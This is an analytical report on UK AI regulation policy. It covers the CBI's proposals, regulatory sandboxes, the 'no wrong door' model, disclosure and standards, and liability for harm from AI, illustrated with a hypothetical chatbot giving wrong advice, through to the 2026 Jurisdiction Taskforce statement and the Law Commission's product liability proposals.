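The government returned to the idea of a multi-sector sandbox in October 2025, when it announced the AI Growth Lab. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra described a sandbox for the whole economy. Regulators would temporarily modify some rules and closely supervise firms as they tested products in real conditions.

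This is very close in scope to what the CBI requested in 2023, but it involves a larger change to the law. Regulators can advise and supervise firms under their existing powers, and can often relax rules they wrote themselves. They generally cannot suspend a requirement in an Act of Parliament, so the government needs the Regulating for Growth Bill to provide that power. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* listed medicines and autonomous ships among the other technologies the government wanted to test in sandboxes.

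Technology companies welcomed the plan. A vice president at the software company Informatica told IT Brief UK that sandboxes could become one of the country's most important tools for getting economic value from AI. Others asked which protections the government might relax. In a House of Lords debate in March, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules the Lab could never modify (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lloyd replied that the Lab would have built-in safeguards.

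The bill would also strengthen regulators' existing legal duty to consider economic growth and let ministers steer how they carry it out. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expected these ministerial powers to be especially controversial in the Lords, because they could weaken regulators' independence. The powers might let the government press two regulators towards a common position, which the CBI's Hub would have had no way to do.

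In August 2026 the Growth Lab was still a proposal, and there is no clear sign that Parliament has passed the bill since. Meanwhile, sandboxes for single sectors have continued. The medicines regulator's AI Airlock, which tests medical devices that use AI, now has funding for several years, according to the UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026).

### "No wrong door"

Firms were still making the CBI's original complaint in 2026. Parliament changed the law on automated decisions in 2025, and the ICO published draft guidance on the changes in March 2026. Financial Institutions News (2026) reported that in July the banking technologists Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan produced a plan for AI in financial services, which called for a single, authoritative source of guidance from all the sector's regulators. The CBI had used a financial firm to illustrate the same problem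 more than three years earlier.

In August the CBI published a new answer, *The adoption decade* (2026), with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. It drew on a taskforce of large companies, including Lloyds Banking Group, AstraZeneca and BT. The CBI and Oliver Wyman concluded that firms needed a clear way into the existing system, not another body to approve their products.

Under the proposed "no wrong door" model, a firm could take its question to any relevant regulator. That regulator would explain which parts it was responsible for, name the other regulators involved and indicate how existing rules were likely to apply. In complicated cases, a named case lead would coordinate the answer. The DRCF would handle questions for the digital regulators and RIO would bring in the others. They would also publish a map of the regulators relevant to common uses of AI, with contact points, case studies,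 the evidence regulators usually ask for and expected timescales.

The map closely resembles the roadmap that the CBI wanted from its Hub in 2023. The main difference is that the CBI no longer asked for a new institution. It now relied on the DRCF, whose form it had once told the government not to copy, and on RIO, which did not exist in 2023. It still wanted the Cabinet Office to lead, this time by setting up the arrangement with two other departments. The government had recently divided DSIT's responsibilities for AI, digital policy and innovation between these three departments.

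The new model would be quicker to set up than a Hub, but each regulator would have to do more. Staff at a small regulator would have to know enough about other regulators' rules to give a useful first answer, and CBI and Oliver Wyman accepted that this would take more AI expertise and capacity. Conflicts between regulators would remain difficult because the case lead could not approve products or take over a regulator's legal responsibilities. A firm might learn how regulators planned to reach a joint position without any guarantee that they would reach one.

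The report suggested making regulators more helpful by using the stronger growth duty in the Regulating for Growth Bill. In 2023 the CBI had argued that a legal duty to consider the AI principles could make regulators less flexible, but it now saw a legal duty to consider growth as a way to make them more responsive.

Narayan, the AI minister, called the report "a welcome contribution" in the CBI's press release *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth* (2026). Narayan's statement covered training and funding for AI adoption but contained no commitment to the "no wrong door" service or the map.

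## The five principles and legal clarity for business

The CBI thought the white paper's five principles were mostly the right ones. It asked for one more, on growth, and had doubts about how regulators would interpret the others. It also wanted firms to know in advance what the law required of them, and it wanted as few binding rules as possible.

### The missing growth principle

None of the five principles mentioned AI's potential to support innovation and growth. The CBI proposed adding this, using the OECD's principle of "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" as a guide. Otherwise, it argued, regulators would weigh the risks of using AI but overlook the risks of not using it. A medical regulator, for example, is more likely to hear about patients harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool than about patients who would have been diagnosed earlier if it had approved a good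 tool sooner.

The OECD's principle is broader than the CBI's purpose because it covers reducing inequality and protecting the environment as well as growth. A regulator applying the whole principle might therefore sometimes have restricted a profitable use of AI.

Half of respondents thought the framework struck the right balance between innovation and risk, but some thought it already put innovation and growth ahead of safety. The UK government's list of additions suggested by respondents included human rights, sustainability and data quality, but not growth. The government left the five principles unchanged, arguing that they did not need to repeat laws that regulators already had to follow on matters such as human rights.

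The government did not reply directly to the request for a growth principle, but it could have made the same argument. Since 2017, most national regulators have had a legal duty to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty*. Any action they take must also be necessary and proportionate (the department's *Growth Duty Statutory Guidance* (2024)). The CBI's submission did not mention this duty. Its case for a growth principle was strongest for Ofcom and for the energy and water regulators, Ofgem and Ofwat, because the duty did not cover them until May 2024.

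The UK government says the stronger duty in the Regulating for Growth Bill would require regulators to "actively support economic growth" alongside their core responsibilities and report on how they did so. It has also said that this would not undermine core objectives such as safety (Pinsent Masons). A reporting requirement that Parliament passed in 2016 had still not come into force by May 2024. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, doubted that a stronger duty would make much difference to regulators' decisions without other changes. Until the bill becomes law, regulators' growth duty requires them only to consider growth.

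### Telling people when AI is used

The CBI opposed a general rule that organisations must tell people when they use AI. It thought this would undermine a context-based approach and pointed out that even the EU's stricter AI Act seemed likely to exempt some uses, such as research. This is a good argument against a rule for every use, since customers would gain little from being told that a company uses AI to filter spam or plan delivery routes.

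This argument is weaker against a rule for important decisions about people. Later in its submission, the CBI described laws in American states that stop employers from secretly using automated hiring programs. Such a rule also depends on context, but the CBI did not say whether it would accept one in the UK.

A majority of respondents agreed that requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would improve transparency, but the UK government had not asked whether the benefit would justify the cost. Some of those who disagreed thought labelling would be too burdensome. Others thought labels would not be enough. In answer to a separate question, nearly half of respondents said consumers should be able to tell when and how an organisation was using AI.

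Most respondents also thought that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to challenge decisions or get redress. They said AI-related harm could be hard to identify and going to court was expensive. Some suggested an AI ombudsman. The CBI expected clear guidance to help regulators improve redress, and it supported the government's decision not to create extensive new rights for individuals. But guidance does little for a rejected job applicant who never learns that software drew up the shortlist. The CBI left this problem unsolved because it opposed a general disclosure rule and did not propose a narrower one.

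The government did not introduce a general disclosure rule or an ombudsman. It said it would keep studying which transparency measures were most useful, and that regulators were already working on redress within their existing powers. However, it required all its departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools in decisions. It planned to extend the standard across the wider public sector, but not to private companies.

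### What "fair" and "explainable" mean

The CBI warned that some of the wording in the principles already had a legal meaning. Under data protection law, for example, organisations must process personal data fairly. The white paper's fairness principle also covered unfair market outcomes. An insurer could use its customers' data as it had told them it would, yet charge loyal customers more than new ones for the same policy. The data protection regulator might not object, but the financial regulator might consider the prices unfair. The CBI wanted the government to watch for conflicts between meanings and issue guidance when they arose.

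The CBI also pointed out that specialists and the public have different standards for what counts as "explainable". An engineer checking a credit model may want to know how much weight it gives each piece of data, while someone refused a loan probably wants to know the main reason and what they could do about it. The CBI asked for principles flexible enough to cover both. The white paper already allowed for this by calling only for "appropriate" explainability.

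The CBI's main remedy was for each regulator to issue clear guidance on how it would interpret the principles. It said regulators "must" do this and recommended "requirements" for them to do so, without saying who would impose those requirements. Ministers can ask an independent regulator to publish guidance but usually need a legal power to compel it. The CBI had opposed even a legal duty on regulators to consider the principles.

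In February 2024 the UK government published initial guidance to help regulators apply the principles and planned to update it by the summer. Businesses still had to look to each regulator for advice about their own products. Some had already started providing it. The ICO, for instance, had updated its guidance on AI and data protection to cover fairness.

### Definitions, risk frameworks and standards

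The CBI mostly used "legal clarity" to mean help with understanding and meeting existing obligations. It supported the white paper's loose approach to defining AI, which used adaptivity and autonomy, because a fixed definition could easily cover more technology than intended. But if each regulator wrote its own definition, a company with two regulators might have to work with two definitions.

The CBI wanted its proposed Hub to write voluntary guidelines that regulators could use to assess the risk of an AI application and decide whether it needed oversight. The Hub would not label applications as high or low risk itself. The CBI wanted the guidelines to match the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. A company working in the UK and the US could then use much of the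 same assessment in both countries. The UK government said it was considering a framework similar to NIST's but did not commit to one.

Technical standards are agreed methods for tasks such as testing a system or managing its risks. The CBI wanted them to stay voluntary because many AI standards were unfinished, and making them compulsory might freeze their development. It also wanted AI regulation kept clearly separate from the AI Standards Hub, a government-backed service that helps organisations use standards and take part in writing them. Along with standards, the CBI supported assurance, such as independent audits and certification, partly to avoid "hard line, statutory regulation".

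Respondents strongly supported standards and assurance. Some wanted outside checks such as bias audits, and a small number wanted legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The government kept the standards voluntary, as the CBI had asked. But it also planned a scheme called AI Management Essentials, which would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI products. It said it would consult on making this standard compulsory for public sector contracts.

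The CBI did not mention this plan in its explainer for members. Instead, in the section on its request for voluntary standards, it reported that the government expected voluntary measures to work at first but mandatory ones to become necessary later. The government had said this about developers of the most powerful AI models, not about technical standards.

### Compatibility with foreign rules

In *Regulating AI*, the CBI warned that if British rules conflicted with those abroad, American and European developers might keep products out of the UK, leaving British businesses to pay more for worse AI. British AI companies might also struggle to export, and multinational companies might develop their products elsewhere.

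The CBI wanted the UK to work closely with the EU, the United States and the G7, and to update its own framework as foreign rules changed. It also thought the UK could influence regulation abroad, as it had when California drew heavily on a British code for protecting children online.

The CBI preferred the UK's approach over the EU's AI Act, but it described the Act inconsistently. It first called the Act "risk-based" and then, in the same paragraph, said it would impose "strict non-risk based rules". The first description was right, since the Act places heavier requirements on riskier uses.

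A British company selling a recruitment tool in France has to comply with the EU AI Act even if British rules are lighter. Common technical standards are a more promising way to help exporters, because a company may be able to use the same tests and records in several markets. The UK government planned to seek compatibility with other countries' rules through standards, assurance and international agreements. It promised "appropriate levels of coherence" with other systems but did not say which foreign rules it would follow.

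### Who is responsible when a chatbot is wrong

The CBI asked for liability guidance because many companies can contribute to one AI product. Responsibility may not lie only with the developer, and customers usually see just the final service. The CBI wanted the guidance to begin with generative AI, as the Vallance review had recommended, and then cover other kinds of AI.

A hypothetical example shows why companies were unsure. An online shop buys a customer service chatbot from a software company, which built it on another developer's general-purpose model. The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a roof rack will fit her car, so she buys it. The rack comes loose on the motorway and damages her car.

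The customer's simplest claim is against the shop. Consumer law requires goods to be fit for any particular purpose the buyer makes known before the sale, and the customer told the chatbot which car she had. The shop cannot use its terms and conditions to escape this duty.

The shop can try to recover its costs from the software company, but whether it succeeds will depend on their contract. If the contract limits the software company's liability to the price of a year's subscription, the shop may have to bear most of the loss. The software company may face similar limits in its own contract with the model's developer.

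The customer could also sue the software company directly. As she has no contract with it, she would probably have to prove that it was careless, perhaps because it never tested the chatbot's answers about which products fit which cars. The evidence would be in the company's files. A claim against the model's developer would be harder still, since the developer may not have known that anyone was using its model to sell roof racks.

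The shop could easily end up paying, even though it knows the least about how the chatbot works. The UK government described a similar problem in its 2024 response, using the example of a fictional accountancy firm that bought a biased recruitment tool. The firm would usually be responsible under equality law, although the developers of the tool and of its underlying model were better placed to prevent the bias. The government worried that this could discourage businesses from adopting AI and leave developers with too little reason to fix their products.

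Liability guidance could have led the shop to negotiate a better contract or stop the chatbot from answering questions about fit, but it could not have made the software company pay. Most respondents doubted that applying the principles through existing law would share responsibility fairly, and just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability. Respondents did not clearly agree on who should be liable. The government said there was "no easy answer" and continued to study the question.

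The CBI did not get the liability guidance or the growth principle it sought, and its explainer for members mentioned neither. This made the government's response look closer to the CBI's position than it was, although the explainer also left out a success, the absence of a general disclosure rule.

### Certainty without binding rules

The CBI's wish for certainty is compatible with its dislike of new rules when the law is already clear but firms do not know what it says, because guidance can then explain it. The CBI was also right, when it criticised the Canadian bill, that a badly drafted law can create uncertainty.

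The two wishes conflict when existing law is unclear or unfair. A regulator's guidance does not bind the courts, and another regulator may take a different view. A company that follows a voluntary standard has useful evidence that it took care, but a judge can still find it liable. If the government wants developers to bear more of the cost of their mistakes, or to promise companies they won't be liable, it will usually need to change the law.

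### Liability for AI harm in 2026

Businesses got detailed liability guidance in July 2026, three years after the CBI asked for it. It came from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the group, and the Ministry of Justice supports it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Courts and lawyers have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

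The Taskforce concluded that English law could largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). It defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous" (Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*), leaving out adaptivity, the other characteristic in the white paper's definition.

The Taskforce's conclusions fit the roof rack example. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, a business cannot avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harm they could not have foreseen. The Taskforce thought a developer or deployer could be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable (Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI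 harms*). If a criminal misuses the system, the company that made or deployed it will probably not be liable, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse.

Legal IT Insider reported that the Taskforce also found professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. The CBI had wanted a growth principle so that regulators would consider the risk of not using AI. In some cases, ordinary negligence law may already make professionals consider that risk.

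The statement is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton), and it describes the current law rather than proposing changes. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, is considering changes to product liability. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people can claim compensation for injury and some property damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The Act applies to physical products (Pinsent Masons). The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

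In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposed treating software and AI systems as products, including those that customers download or use online. The customer with the roof rack might then be able to claim against the software company without proving carelessness, though she would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the damage. When evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, the commission proposes that courts could presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise.

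These changes would give customers a stronger claim against developers than guidance alone could. The commission also expects the changes to give businesses more certainty about their risks. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it plans to publish final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to change the law, so the new rules are unlikely to apply before 2028.
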